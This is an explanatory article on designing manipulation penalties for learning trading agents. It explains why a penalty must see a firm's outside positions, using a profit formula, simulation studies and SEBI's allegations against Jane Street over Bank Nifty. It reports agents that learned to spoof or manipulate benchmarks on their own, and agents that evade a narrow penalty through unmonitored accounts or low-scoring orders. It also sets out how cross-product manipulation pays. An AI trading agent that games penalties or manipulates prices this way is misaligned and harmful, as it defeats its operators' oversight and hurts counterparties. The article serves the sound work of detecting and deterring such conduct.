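# Firm-Wide Positions and Manipulation Penalties for Trading Agents

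## Manipulation, penalties and what a penalty can observe

A trading agent is a program that decides which orders to send to a financial market. Some agents learn from experience, through training that rewards them for making money without specifying how. Such an agent may learn to profit from market manipulation, which roughly means pushing a price to a level that ordinary trading would not have produced.

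One remedy is a manipulation penalty, an amount that the agent's operator subtracts from the reward, or charges at run time, when the agent's orders look manipulative. Choosing the data for the penalty is difficult because trading firms hold many positions at once. A trade that loses money in one market may make money through options, index positions or other contracts elsewhere in the same firm. If the penalty is calculated without those holdings, a profitable manipulation may look like an ordinary trading loss.

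### Books, derivatives, indices and benchmarks

An order book lists the standing offers to buy and sell one instrument on one trading venue, each with its price and quantity. A trader who buys a lot at once takes the cheapest offer first, then the next cheapest, and so drives the price up. This effect of one's own trading on the price is called price impact.

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, its underlying. An option on a share gives its holder the right to buy or sell the share at a fixed price, the strike. A future commits two parties to trade the underlying at a set price on a later date. With many derivatives, however, the underlying never changes hands, and one party pays the other the difference in cash.

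An index is a single number calculated from several prices, such as the S&P 500 for large American companies. A benchmark is a published price or index used to settle contracts, such as a closing price or an average of the day's trades weighted by volume. The settlement window is the period whose prices determine what such a contract pays. *Assessing Market Manipulation Claims in Benchmark Trading Matters* (End, Haas and Leonard, 2026) describes benchmarks as the reference for trillions of dollars of commercial contracts and the settlement mechanism for derivative markets.

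### Trigger, nexus and target

Statutes tend to define manipulation either as fraud or as the creation of an artificial price, and neither definition is easy to apply to a page of trading data. Ledgerwood and Carpenter (2012), in *A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation*, proposed a description that is easier to work with. They split a price-based manipulation into three parts:

- The trigger is the act that moves a price, typically a trade.
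- The nexus is the link from that price to other contracts.
- The target is the position that gains when the price moves.

They call the trigger "price-making" because it helps set the price, and the target "price-taking" because its value depends on a price set by someone else's trades or by the manipulator's own trades elsewhere.

Suppose a share trades at $50.00, and a bank has a contract that pays it 100,000 times the amount by which the day's closing price exceeds $50.00. In the last minutes of the day, the bank's trading agent buys 20,000 shares at an average of $50.10, and the share closes at $50.20. By the next morning the price has drifted back, and the agent sells the shares at $50.00. The purchase is the trigger, the contract is the target, and the closing price is the nexus because the contract settles on it. The bank loses $2,000 on the shares and collects $20,000 on the contract.

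Real cases follow much the same pattern. The hedge fund Amaranth held large positions in natural-gas futures. According to Ledgerwood and Carpenter, from February 2006 its energy traders bought futures at relatively high prices and then sold them during the 30-minute window that set the settlement price of the March contract. The futures lost money, but Amaranth also held swaps and options, including swaps on another exchange, that gained as the settlement price fell. The traders did the same with the April and May contracts. Two US regulators brought actions, which the fund settled in 2009.

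A losing trade is only one kind of trigger. False news can move a price at no cost to the person who spreads it, and a trader with real market power can make money on the trigger itself. Ledgerwood and Carpenter focus on losing trades because these are the least obvious of the three. They also measure the loss against what the trader could have earned instead, so a trade with an accounting profit can still count as a losing trade if the trader knowingly passed up a better one.

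A loss proves little by itself. Ledgerwood and Carpenter point out that about half of all trades in a fair market lose money, and a firm with an honest hedge also takes its position before the price moves. The $2,000 loss in the example is suspicious because of the contract, which the share's order book doesn't show. Ledgerwood and Carpenter warn that an investigator may be unable to observe the target, for instance when the trader acquired derivatives off-exchange. A firm that polices its own agent should be more able to observe it, since the firm is a party to its own contracts, but the records still have to reach the system that calculates the penalty.

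### Rewards, penalties and hard limits

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent receives data about the market and its own holdings, picks an action such as buying, selling or waiting, and receives a number called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that it more often picks actions that lead to a high total reward. If the designers care about something but leave it out of the reward, it has no influence on the training.

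*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) contains a compact example of a reward with a penalty in it:

$$r_t = \frac{e_t R_{t+1} - c\,|e_t - e_{t-1}|}{\hat{\sigma}_t + \epsilon} - \lambda\,\mathbf{1}[\text{stress}_t]\,e_t$$

Here $e_t$ is the agent's exposure, which is 0 if it holds nothing, ½ if it is half invested and 1 if it is fully invested. The numerator is the return on that exposure minus a transaction cost $c$ for changing the position, where $R_{t+1}$ is the asset's return over the next period. Dividing by recent volatility $\hat{\sigma}_t$ (plus a small constant $\epsilon$) makes calm and turbulent periods comparable. The last term is the penalty, which is zero in normal times. In a crash, it is $\lambda$ for a fully invested agent and $\lambda/2$ for a half-invested one.

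That penalty concerns crashes. A manipulation penalty can sit in the same place, and its simplest form is

$$\text{reward} = \text{trading profit} - \lambda m,$$

where $m$ is a score for how manipulative the agent's orders look and $\lambda$ converts the score into money. The score can be very crude. The same paper models a manipulator, as a stand-in for front-running (trading ahead of someone else's order) and wash trading (trading with oneself to fake activity), by adding a bonus for turnover, and it models a cautious trader partly by adding a penalty for turnover. Turnover is easy to measure, but plenty of honest traders have a lot of it. Note too that every quantity in the first formula belongs to a single asset. If the firm also held an option on that asset, the agent's reward would be exactly the same.

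A hard limit blocks an order instead of charging for it. When the target is large, a penalty may be too small to deter manipulation. Suppose the agent in the example earns reward for the contract's gain as well as for its share trades, and the penalty for buying heavily near the close is $5,000. The manipulation still nets $13,000, so training will favour it. A rule against buying more than 10,000 shares in the last ten minutes would stop it whatever the contract paid. The rule would also stop an agent that had a good reason to buy at the close, which is the main reason to use a penalty instead.

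In an early experiment, reported in *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2023) built a spoofer, a trader that places orders it means to cancel in order to mislead others about supply or demand. He hand-coded it, put it into a simulated stock market and trained a recogniser on its sequences of activity. He then replaced it with an agent that simply maximised profit, and this agent learned to spoof on its own. Finally, he used the recogniser to reshape the agent's reward and to alter the actions it selected. Altering actions is closer to a hard limit than to a penalty. The agent avoided spoofing and stayed profitable, though spoofing would have earned it more.

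Later work suggests that a learning agent can find a manipulation with very little help. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, simulated a market with one asset, where a trade of size $v$ shifts the price permanently by $\theta v^{0.1}$. Price impact therefore grows much more slowly than order size. Ten purchases of one unit raise the price by $10\theta$, while a single sale of ten units lowers it by only about $1.26\theta$. A trader can buy slowly, sell quickly, finish with no holding and make a profit, provided that the extra cost of trading fast is less than the gain.

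At intermediate volatility, their agent found profitable round trips of this general kind without being given the formula. It also beat a rival method that was given the correct formula but had to estimate its parameters from the same amount of data. At low volatility the rival did better, and at high volatility neither method found anything to exploit. The simulation used an unusually strong form of the effect, so it doesn't show how often real agents would succeed. It does show that a plain cash-flow reward can be enough for an agent to learn to find these round trips.

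The round trips of Tsaknaki and colleagues begin and end in one market, and can be detected from that market's orders and cash flows alone. Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, had already simulated a manipulator that stood to gain from a benchmark, using both simple "zero-intelligence" strategies and strategies from deep reinforcement learning. The manipulator earned less from its market trades and significantly more from the benchmark, so it would have looked like a poor trader to anyone who saw only those trades.

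### Observation scope

The observation scope of a penalty is the set of orders, positions and prices that go into it. It can widen in five steps:

1. One order book: the agent's orders, cancellations and trades in one instrument on one venue, with the quotes around them.
2. One agent's account: everything that the agent trades, in every book, and the positions it has built up.
3. One desk: the positions of all the traders and agents in one business unit, such as share trading.
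4. One legal entity: all the desks of one company.
5. The whole firm: every entity, account, desk and agent in the group. Assigning all their positions to one owner is firm-wide attribution.

How much of the firm a penalty must cover to include the bank's contract depends on who holds the contract. If the agent bought it, the agent's own account is enough. If a derivatives desk in the same company holds it, the penalty has to cover the legal entity, and if a sister company holds it, the penalty has to cover the whole firm. At any narrower scope, the data contain only a purchase near the close that lost $2,000.

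A system could cover every account in the group and still miss some instruments, for example by collecting every share trade but no swaps. *Manipulation, Informed Trading, and Regulation in Leveraged Event-Linked Markets* (2026) gives a reason to worry about gaps in both accounts and instruments. It argues that, in leveraged trading on the outcome of events, higher margin requirements (the deposit a trader must put up) can push manipulators to split positions across accounts or use correlated venues. Surveillance then has to establish both who moved the price and who benefited. This is an argument about incentives, without measurements of how often traders respond this way, but it applies with some force to an agent in training. If a penalty covers one account and the reward covers several, the agent's easiest way to earn a high reward may be to use the accounts that the penalty omits.

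### Trading in one product to affect another

EU law covers this conduct expressly. In the recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014), the Market Abuse Regulation, the legislators recognised that manipulation can extend across spot and derivatives markets and that an off-exchange derivative can profit from a manipulated reference price. Article 12, in the text that the European Union (2024) consolidated in December 2024, covers trades and orders that secure, or are likely to secure, the price of "one or several financial instruments" at an abnormal or artificial level. There is an exception for legitimate trades that conform with an accepted market practice. The article also covers any behaviour that manipulates the calculation of a benchmark, and Article 15 bans attempts as well as completed manipulation. (A newer consolidation bears the date 5 June 2026.)

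*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/522* (European Commission, 2016) uses the term "cross-product manipulation" for trading in one instrument "to improperly position the price of a related financial instrument", whether on the same venue, on another or off-venue. Its listed warning signs include a trade that keeps an underlying's price above or below the strike of a related derivative at expiry. The general definitions in Article 12 do not require the trader to have profited, so a firm cannot rule out manipulation just because it finds no position that gained from an order.

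US law covers similar conduct under two broader concepts, fraud and the artificial price. According to Ledgerwood and Carpenter, under the rules as of 2012 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, could bring either type of case, while the securities and energy regulators relied on fraud. *A Comparison of Anti-Manipulation Rules* (Ledgerwood and Harris, 2012) found that the American and European rules for gas and electricity markets prohibited strikingly similar behaviour but had no common standard for defining it.

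In one of the American cases, the CFTC accused Anthony DiPlacido, a floor broker, of moving the settlement prices of electricity futures in 1998, and a federal appeals court upheld the finding against him in 2009. The contracts that gained belonged to his client, the energy company Avista. Anyone observing only DiPlacido's own account would have seen the trades that moved the prices but not the contracts that gained.

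Widening the scope has drawbacks, however. Some firms maintain information barriers, which are rules or systems that stop one part of the firm from seeing another part's positions. Each added desk or subsidiary also brings records that may arrive late or incomplete. A designer would therefore want the narrowest of the five scopes that still lets the penalty work.

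## Why one order book is not enough

The bank in the closing-price example gave up $2,000 on its shares to collect $20,000 on a contract. A short formula shows when such a trade is profitable and why it can't be identified from the order book alone.

### The manipulator's profit

Under linear price impact, each share an agent buys raises the price by $k$ dollars, however many it has already bought, so buying $q$ shares raises the price by $kq$. The agent pays the old price for the first share and about $kq$ more for the last, so on average it overpays by $kq/2$ per share, or $kq^2/2$ in total. If the price then drifts back and the agent sells at the old price, it loses that amount.

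Now suppose the firm has other contracts that gain $H$ dollars for every dollar the share price rises. $H$ is the firm's linked exposure: the money it gains or loses on its other holdings when a price that the agent can move changes by one unit. For the purposes of profit, the firm is in the position of someone who already owns $H$ shares. When the agent moves the price by $kq$, those contracts gain $kqH$, and the firm's net profit is

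$$\Pi(q) = kqH - \tfrac{1}{2}kq^2.$$

One more share adds about $kH$ to the gain and $kq$ to the loss, so buying more raises profit while $q$ is below $H$. Profit peaks at $q = H$, where it equals $kH^2/2$, and falls back to zero at $q = 2H$.

The closing-price example had $k$ = $0.00001 and $H$ = 100,000. With those values, the formula gives:

| Shares bought | Price move | Loss in the order book | Gain on the contract | Firm's net profit |
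|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $0.10 | $500 | $10,000 | $9,500 |
| 20,000 | $0.20 | $2,000 | $20,000 | $18,000 |
| 50,000 | $0.50 | $12,500 | $50,000 | $37,500 |
| 100,000 | $1.00 | $50,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| 150,000 | $1.50 | $112,500 | $150,000 | $37,500 |
| 200,000 | $2.00 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $0 |

At the peak, the agent buys 100,000 shares and moves the price by $1. The order book shows a $50,000 loss, but the firm as a whole gains $50,000. The bank in the example bought only 20,000 shares, but it earned ten dollars on the contract for each dollar it lost on the shares. In general, this ratio is $2H/q$, so smaller manipulations return more per dollar lost.

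The formula makes several simplifying assumptions. Impact is linear, lasts until the contract settles and then fades completely. The agent's own sale doesn't push the price down. The contract settles on the final price, $H$ is fixed in advance, nobody else reacts, and there are no fees or random price moves. Changing these assumptions mostly changes the amounts:

- If selling pushes the price down as much as buying pushed it up, the loss doubles to $kq^2$. The best purchase is then $H/2$, and the best profit in the example drops to $25,000.
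- If the impact is permanent until the agent's own sales undo it, the agent sells at the same average price it paid. The firm keeps the whole gain on the contract, and the order book shows no loss at all.
- If the contract settles on an average that moves only half as far as the final price, the best purchase is again $H/2$ and the best profit is $12,500.
- If impact is concave, each extra share moves the price less than the one before. Tsaknaki and colleagues cite a large body of evidence that the impact of individual trades typically has this shape. With impact that grows as the square root of the order size, the best purchase is once more $H/2$.

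Fees could make a manipulation with a small $H$ unprofitable, and random price moves make any manipulation riskier. In every version above, though, some purchase is profitable if $H$ is positive, and a negative $H$ gives the firm the same reason to sell. If $H$ is zero, the formula gives only a loss, so the agent does best not to trade.

### How large the outside position can be

The peak profit grows with the square of $H$, so a firm with twice the exposure can make four times as much. Zhang (2019) points out that the volume of derivative contracts settled on a benchmark is often much larger than the volume of trades used to calculate it. A firm with a large contract position may therefore be able to move the benchmark with relatively small trades. If the firm in the example had an $H$ of 1,000,000, buying 100,000 shares would still cost $50,000 but bring in $1 million. In 2025, India's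 securities regulator accused the trading firm Jane Street of a pattern of this kind involving index options.

According to Zhang's theory, however, derivative contracts can far outweigh the underlying trades without creating large incentives to manipulate, provided that the underlying market is competitive. Competition can be represented by a small $k$ in the formula, because a purchase barely moves the price if many traders are ready to sell as soon as it rises. With $k$ at a tenth of its value in the example, the peak profit falls from $50,000 to $5,000.

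Zhang also proposes a manipulation index. A firm could use such a measure to decide which markets to monitor most closely. But the profit formula depends on an individual firm's exposure, which market-wide figures don't include. Even if a benchmark's typical user would gain little from manipulating it, a firm with an unusually large position may still profit from doing so.

### Two firms with identical orders

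Suppose firm A has the contract, so its $H$ is 100,000. Firm B has no derivatives. It runs a fund that must buy 100,000 shares by tonight's close, because clients have just paid in money and the fund has promised them the closing price. Both firms' agents send the same orders at the same times and prices. Each buys 100,000 shares, pushes the price up by $1 and overpays by $50,000.

Let $m$ be any manipulation score that uses only the orders and the market's response to them. These inputs are identical for firm A and firm B, so $m$ is the same for both, whether it is a simple count of late purchases or the output of a neural network with years of training data. A better algorithm can't help, because the data doesn't include the difference between the two firms. More order data can't help either if the firms' orders match there too.

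To deter firm A, the penalty has to exceed its profit however many shares it buys. For 10,000 shares, that means more than $9,500. An honest buyer of 10,000 shares would face the same penalty but loses only $500 to price impact, so the penalty would raise its cost about twentyfold. If the designers instead choose a penalty that honest buyers can tolerate, such as $500, firm A can pay it and keep $9,000.

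In most real cases, a manipulator's orders may differ from an honest trader's in ways that a score can detect. The manipulator may concentrate its purchases in the settlement window and take offers as fast as possible, whereas an honest buyer usually tries to keep the price from moving. A score would probably catch crude attempts, but index funds and hedgers also have good reasons to trade in the settlement window. And an agent that trains against the score has a reason to find orders that score low and still move the price. The more its orders resemble honest ones, the closer it comes to the case of firms A and B.

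A long record of orders might also reveal $H$ indirectly, for example if a firm buys heavily only on days when its contracts settle. But a firm that polices its own agent doesn't need to estimate $H$ this way, because it already has the number in its records. Knowing $H$ isn't enough to identify manipulation, since an honest hedger can also have a large $H$, but it does distinguish firm A from firm B.

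### The Michigan experiments

*An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, 2019), from the University of Michigan, describes a simulation of something close to firm A. The simulation had one order book for a single security, ten background traders and one manipulator. Each run lasted 10,000 time steps, and each trader arrived at random times, about 50 times per run on average. On each arrival, the trader withdrew any order still waiting and placed a new order to buy or sell one unit. No trader could own more than 10 units (long) or owe more than 10 (short).

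The background traders followed a "zero-intelligence" strategy. Each one estimated the security's value at the end of the run, adjusted that estimate for its private preference for holding more or less of the security, and asked for a random profit margin. The security's value varied around a mean of 100,000, and the margins ranged from 0 to 1,000.

The benchmark was the volume-weighted average price of all trades in the run. The team chose it because *Robust Benchmark Design* (Duffie and Dworczak, 2014) had found it comparatively hard to distort. Since every trade in the simulation was for one unit, the benchmark was the average trade price.

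The manipulator had outside holdings $\psi$ of either +40 or −40 units, and its payoff was

$$V = V_{\text{market}} + \psi\beta,$$

where $V_{\text{market}}$ is what it made by trading and $\beta$ is the final benchmark. The holdings $\psi$ play the role of $H$. At +40, each point on the benchmark was worth four times as much to the manipulator as a point on the largest position it could build in the market itself. The payoff included the outside holdings, so the manipulator had a reason to accept trading losses; some designers propose to keep a firm's holdings out of an agent's reward for this very reason.

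The manipulation strategy was simple and hand-coded. The manipulator priced its orders as a background trader would, then added a fixed amount if it wanted a higher benchmark or subtracted it if it wanted a lower one. It could choose a shift of 0 (no manipulation), 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000. The researchers looked for equilibria, which are combinations of strategies that no trader could improve on by switching alone, in three markets that differed in volatility and quality of information. They simulated each combination they examined at least 50,000 times. In each market, they found an equilibrium in which the manipulator chose a shift of 2,500, or 2.5% of the mean value. The choice of 2,500 over 5,000 fits the profit formula, in which pushing the price too far reduces the manipulator's profit.

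The manipulator earned less from trading than in the same markets without manipulation, but its gains from the benchmark more than covered the difference. The background traders also did better, because the manipulator traded with them at prices that were bad for itself. Total trading gains in the market still fell, because the manipulator distorted prices so that units no longer went to the traders who valued them most. The simulation didn't include the people on the other side of the benchmark contracts, but the researchers argue that those people would bear much of the cost.

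The background traders gain from the manipulation and, as Shearer and colleagues note, have no incentive to stop it. Under any penalty based on how much an agent's orders hurt its trading partners within the order book, this manipulator would count as harmless or even helpful.

In 2022, Shearer and Rauterberg added strategies learned through deep reinforcement learning and got results in the same direction, so the pattern isn't limited to a hand-coded rule.

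The 2019 experiment tested only one type of manipulation strategy, probably not the most effective one, and only one simple benchmark, as its authors acknowledge. It also tested only holdings of ±40, so the results don't show how small an outside position can be before manipulation stops being profitable. Knowing that threshold would help a firm decide which positions it can safely leave out of its penalty.

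### A cap on price impact

The most serious objection to collecting positions is that a hard limit could prevent manipulation without them. An exchange or a firm could forbid any trader from moving the price by more than, say, 10 cents during the settlement window. Firms A and B would face the same rule, so nobody would need to tell them apart.

With the example's value of $k$, such a cap limits each firm to 10,000 shares and cuts firm A's profit from $50,000 to $9,500. It also protects everyone else whose contracts settle on the closing price, because a single manipulator can't move that price by more than 10 cents. A firm can apply the cap without waiting for data from its derivatives desk.

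But the cap doesn't make manipulation unprofitable. The 10,000-share limit in the earlier example would have stopped the bank from buying 20,000 shares, yet the bank could still have bought 10,000 and come out $9,500 ahead. If the cap on the price move is $c$, the manipulator's profit at the cap is

$$cH - \frac{c^2}{2k},$$

which still grows with $H$. With an exposure of 1,000,000, a firm can make $99,500 under the 10-cent cap. To keep its profit below about $1,000, the cap would have to be a tenth of a cent, which allows a purchase of just 100 shares. So although the cap can operate without positions, choosing a sensible level for it requires some idea of how large the positions are. The Michigan simulation points the same way: its limit of 10 units on every trader's holdings didn't prevent a manipulator with 40 units outside the market from profiting.

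The cap is also expensive for honest traders. If it applies at each day's close and firm B can buy only then, firm B needs ten days to buy its 100,000 shares. Spreading out the purchase reduces the cost of price impact from $50,000 to $5,000 if the price recovers every night, but it also exposes firm B to price moves that have other causes. If daily moves have a standard deviation of $1, or 2% of the share price, the standard deviation of firm B's total cost is about $169,000. Firm B could have bought slowly without a cap, but it chose to pay the $50,000 because it had promised its clients that day's closing price. The cap removes that option.

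A cap meant to protect the benchmark would also hurt traders with genuine information, and it can make the benchmark less accurate. If a trader learns that the share is worth $51, its purchases would normally push the price from $50 towards $51. Under the cap, that trader must stop at $50.10. Until others find out and buy too, the price is 90 cents too low, and contracts that settle in the meantime pay the wrong amount.

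*Optimal Benchmarks from a Trader's Perspective* (Mitra, 2019) studies a similar conflict in benchmark design. It compares an honest trader with a manipulator in a model of one asset with temporary price impact, and analyses the trade-off between how attainable a benchmark is for the honest trader and how well it resists the manipulator. A cap creates a similar conflict because the tighter it is, the less an honest trader can buy at the price it needs.

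A trader can also split its orders. If the cap applies to each agent separately, ten agents from one firm can each buy 10,000 shares and together move the price by the full $1. So whoever enforces the cap must know which orders come from the same firm, though they needn't know what else the firm holds. Duffie and Dworczak show that if a benchmark's administrator can't detect or deter order splitting, the volume-weighted average is the best benchmark among linear, unbiased formulas. It gives one purchase of 10,000 shares the same weight as ten purchases of 1,000 at the same price, so splitting gains the trader no extra influence.

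For a firm that can see its own positions, a cap works better as a backstop than as a replacement for a penalty. A loose cap would limit the damage if the penalty fails, without forcing firm B to spread its purchase over ten days. A penalty that takes $H$ into account could then apply to firm A's purchases below the cap but not to firm B's.

### Manipulation that one order book can reveal

Some manipulation can be detected from a single order book, without data on the firm's other holdings. Spoofing is the clearest case. Wang and Wellman's *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* simulates a market in which some background traders use the order book to predict prices and others ignore it. False orders can mislead only the traders who use the book. A firm can look for large orders that its agent keeps cancelling just before they would trade, especially if the agent is trading in the opposite direction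 at the same time.

Wash trades are nearly as easy to find, since the buyer and seller are the same. But the firm needs to know who owns each account, because a trade between two of its subsidiaries looks like an ordinary purchase in the order book until someone matches both accounts to one owner. The firm's options and index positions are irrelevant here too.

The single-asset round trips of Tsaknaki and colleagues also belong in this group, since all of the profit appears in the agent's own cash flow. Their agent has no outside holdings, so its $H$ is zero. It could never make money under the linear impact in the profit formula, and its profit comes entirely from the concave impact in their model. In each 21-step run, the trained agent bought in the first 20 steps and sold everything in the last. At intermediate volatility, it earned 0.0005 per run on average, in the model's units of cash.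 The best strategy with two trading speeds, calculated with full knowledge of the market, earned 0.0014.

There is a complication in how the agent learned this pattern. The reward at each step was

$$r_t = S_t v_t - \kappa v_t^2,$$

where $S_t$ is the price, $v_t$ is the amount bought (negative for a sale) and $\kappa$ sets the extra cost of trading fast. In a real cash account a purchase is money spent, but in this formula it adds to the reward. The agent thus had an immediate incentive to buy, whatever its purchases did to later prices. When the researchers reversed the sign of the first term, the agent learned to sell first instead. The tests did measure actual cash, so the profits in the simulation stand. But the training reward wasn't a plain measure of trading profit, and this makes the experiment weaker evidence that an agent would find the same manipulation by pursuing profit alone.

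The Michigan manipulator needs outside holdings but no particular form of price impact. The round-trip agent can profit without outside holdings, provided price impact is concave. A penalty designed to detect round trips would be based on profits in the agent's trading account. Because the Michigan manipulator's trading gains are reduced, its penalty might be zero.

Even if one order book shows that an agent manipulated the price, it may not show how much the firm gained. Suppose an agent uses spoofing to push a closing price up by 10 cents and makes $200 on its share trades. A penalty based on the order book could take away the $200, or even ten times as much. But if the firm also holds contracts with exposure equivalent to 100,000 shares, it gains $10,000 on them and still profits after the penalty.

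## The Bank Nifty case seen at four scopes

On 3 July 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's securities regulator, issued an interim order against four companies of Jane Street, a New York trading firm. SEBI accused them of moving Bank Nifty, an index of twelve Indian bank shares, to profit from options on that index. SEBI issued the order before giving the firm a formal hearing. Jane Street denies the accusation, and no tribunal has ruled on it.

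SEBI's order, reproduced in the National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025), breaks down the trades by stock and market segment, and some of the profits by company, so we can work out roughly what a monitor would have observed at each scope. Amounts are in crore, a unit of 10 million, so ₹4,370 crore is 43.7 billion rupees, or about half a billion US dollars at the time of the trades.

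### The trades of 17 January 2024

SEBI's main example is a day when weekly Bank Nifty options expired. Their payout at expiry depends on the index's closing level, which is based on the volume-weighted average prices of its shares over the last 30 minutes of trading. Calls are options to buy and puts are options to sell, so a trader who sells calls and buys puts gains when the index falls.

The index opened more than 3% below its previous close, after disappointing results from HDFC Bank. Between 09:15 and 11:47, Jane Street bought ₹4,370 crore of the index's constituents, ₹1,852 crore of it in shares and the rest in futures on those shares. Over the same period it added ₹32,115 crore to its short position in index options. That addition was 7.3 times the size of the purchases and brought the short position to ₹39,426 crore. Both option figures are in cash equivalents, meaning the size of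 a direct holding with the same delta.

The imbalance was greater in the first eight minutes, when Jane Street bought ₹572 crore of shares and futures in the six constituents with the most weight and the index rose by about 600 points, or 1.3%. The firm also built a short option position of ₹8,751 crore in those minutes, more than 15 times its purchases. SEBI alleges that the purchases held the index up, which let Jane Street sell calls at higher prices and buy puts at lower ones.

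From 11:49 until the close, Jane Street sold ₹5,372 crore of shares, stock futures and index futures, more than it had bought earlier in the day. SEBI alleges that this second phase pushed the index down and benefited the firm's options position. The firm lost ₹61.6 crore buying and selling shares and futures that day and made ₹735 crore on index options, for a net profit of about ₹673 crore.

Unlike the bank in the closing-price example, which had its contract before it traded, Jane Street built most of its option position while it was buying. Its morning purchases therefore reduced the value of the short position it already had, which complicates any penalty formula.

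Trading in Bank Nifty options that day was 353 times the trading in the twelve underlying shares, measured in cash equivalents. About 1.6 million investors and firms traded the options, while only 4,675 traded all of the top three shares.

### One stock's order book

A monitor with only the order book for ICICI Bank shares, and knowledge of which orders came from Jane Street, would have recorded the firm buying 4.46 million shares in the morning at an average of about ₹997. Those purchases made up 23% of the value traded while Jane Street was buying. Of the firm's orders that led to trades, nearly half had a limit above the last traded price and only about a tenth had one below it. In the afternoon the firm sold almost exactly the same number of shares at an average of about ₹983, losing roughly ₹6 crore.

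So the monitor would have had ample grounds for suspicion, including heavy buying with about 90% of orders at or above the last traded price, a complete reversal within hours, and a loss. A penalty for aggressive trading might well have applied. But a fund that bought the dip and then lost confidence in the trade would have left a similar record.

How much a single book reveals also depends on the book. In HDFC Bank shares, the most heavily traded of the twelve, Jane Street accounted for only about 6% of trading in each phase.

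The contrast is sharper on 10 July 2024, one of six days on which SEBI alleges a different strategy, "extended marking the close". In the last hour of that day, Jane Street sold about ₹2,800 crore of bank shares, stock futures and index futures. Its short position in index options grew from ₹27,225 crore to ₹44,154 crore. The firm's sales were 4% of trading in ICICI Bank shares but 38% of trading in ICICI Bank futures. A monitor assigned only to the shares would have found almost nothing, even though the firm was a dominant seller in the futures.

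SEBI's measure of aggressiveness needs some care if used in a penalty. For each trade, SEBI subtracted the last traded price from the trade's price, then added up the differences. For ICICI Bank shares on the morning of 17 January, the sum was +₹1,652.85 for Jane Street and −₹1,659.30 for everyone else, while the price fell by ₹6.45. Jane Street's sum can't be the amount by which it raised the price, because a share cost only about ₹1,000. The sum includes every small rise, even those that other traders reversed a moment later. It is reasonable evidence that a trader kept buying above the last traded price, but it would be far too high as an estimate of price impact.

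### Shares and futures together

A monitor covering all the bank shares and their futures would have found the same pattern in almost all of them. Jane Street bought eleven of the twelve constituents in the morning and sold all twelve in the afternoon. Its total trading in these shares, their futures and the index future was ₹10,657 crore, about five times the previous day's figure and four times the next day's.

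That is much harder to explain as a change of mind about one bank. Trades across the whole index move the index, and the surge came on the day index options expired. SEBI reports the same two-phase pattern on 14 other days. Over all 15 days, Jane Street lost ₹199.7 crore on its intraday trading in the constituents and made ₹3,914 crore on Bank Nifty options. Even without seeing the options profit, a monitor might reasonably have guessed that a firm that kept trading this way had a position somewhere else.

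It would still have been a guess, because a monitor at this scope cannot tell how large the other position is or whether it gains from a rise or a fall in the index. SEBI argues that the trades in shares and futures had no economic rationale on their own. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because one side of an honest arbitrage often makes no sense on its own either.

The way SEBI chose the days also limits what we can conclude from the totals. It ranked trading days by Jane Street's profit on Bank Nifty options, took the top 30 and kept the 19 on which options expired. After a minute-by-minute review, it kept 17 of those and added one from an earlier inquiry. SEBI says that profits are no sign of illegality and that it used them only to find days worth examining. Even so, the ₹3,914 crore comes from days that SEBI picked largely because they were profitable, so we can't tell from it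 how often Jane Street traded in the same way and made little or lost money.

### One legal entity

SEBI treats the four companies as one group in its analysis of 17 January, and its futures and option figures for that day are group totals. The best guide to who traded what is its table of profits on the National Stock Exchange from January 2023 to March 2025. In crore of rupees, with losses as negative numbers, it reads:

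| Company | Index options | Index futures | Stock options | Stock futures | Shares | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Street Singapore | 31,416 | −105 | 866 | −6,539 | 0 | 25,637 |
| Jane Street Asia Trading | 7,650 | −86 | 35 | −669 | −1 | 6,930 |
| JSI Investments | 4,392 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −287 | 4,105 |
| JSI2 Investments | −169 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −169 |
| Whole group | 43,289 | −191 | 900 | −7,208 | −288 | 36,502 |

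These figures cover all trading days, including the many that SEBI hasn't called manipulative. Still, three of the four companies made large gains on index options and lost money on shares or futures. A monitor that saw only one of those three could have found both a possible trigger and a possible target. The exception was JSI2 Investments, which lost money on options and would have looked like an unlucky trader.

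A single company's accounts would have hidden the scale. JSI Investments, an Indian company, took nearly all of the group's losses on shares. SEBI writes that the group made its same-day reversals in shares through this company, and that Indian rules don't allow foreign portfolio investors to make such trades. But JSI Investments earned only about a tenth of the group's profit on index options. Jane Street Singapore earned most of that profit and took most of the losses on stock futures.

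If JSI Investments made all the share purchases on the morning of 17 January and held a tenth of the new option position, it was short about ₹3,250 crore in options against ₹1,852 crore of shares, a ratio of 1.8 compared with the group's 7.3. Profits may not have been split between companies in the same way as positions, so the true figure could be quite different. On these assumptions, though, a penalty based on JSI Investments alone would have had the right direction for the linked exposure but about a tenth of the right size.

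The exchange itself combined the companies' records. In February 2025, on SEBI's instructions, it sent Jane Street Singapore and JSI Investments a caution letter about their very large combined option positions and about share trades by JSI Investments that favoured those positions. The exchange asked both companies to stop trading in this pattern and to avoid large option positions.

### The whole group

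SEBI attributed the four companies to one owner from their financial statements, their regulatory filings and the janestreet.com domain they gave when opening their trading accounts. The 7.3-to-1 ratio appears only at this scope, and it bears directly on Jane Street's main defence, that it was doing index arbitrage.

Selling a call and buying a put at the same strike pays off like selling a future at that price. If the options imply a higher price for the index than its shares do, a trader can buy the shares, sell the index through options and keep the difference. The gain doesn't depend on where the index goes if the two sides are about equal in size.

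On the morning of 17 January, the purchases offset less than a seventh of the short position that Jane Street added, leaving about ₹27,700 crore unmatched. In the afternoon the firm sold the shares and futures while it was still heavily short in options, so the offset shrank further. Arbitrage could explain some of the trades, but not the position as a whole unless Jane Street held something else that balanced it.

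Jane Street had given SEBI a slightly different explanation in an August 2024 letter, saying that it traded to "remove unwanted delta". The explanation has some merit, since buying bank shares does reduce the risk of being short the index. But the firm was adding to that short position seven times as fast as it was hedging it.

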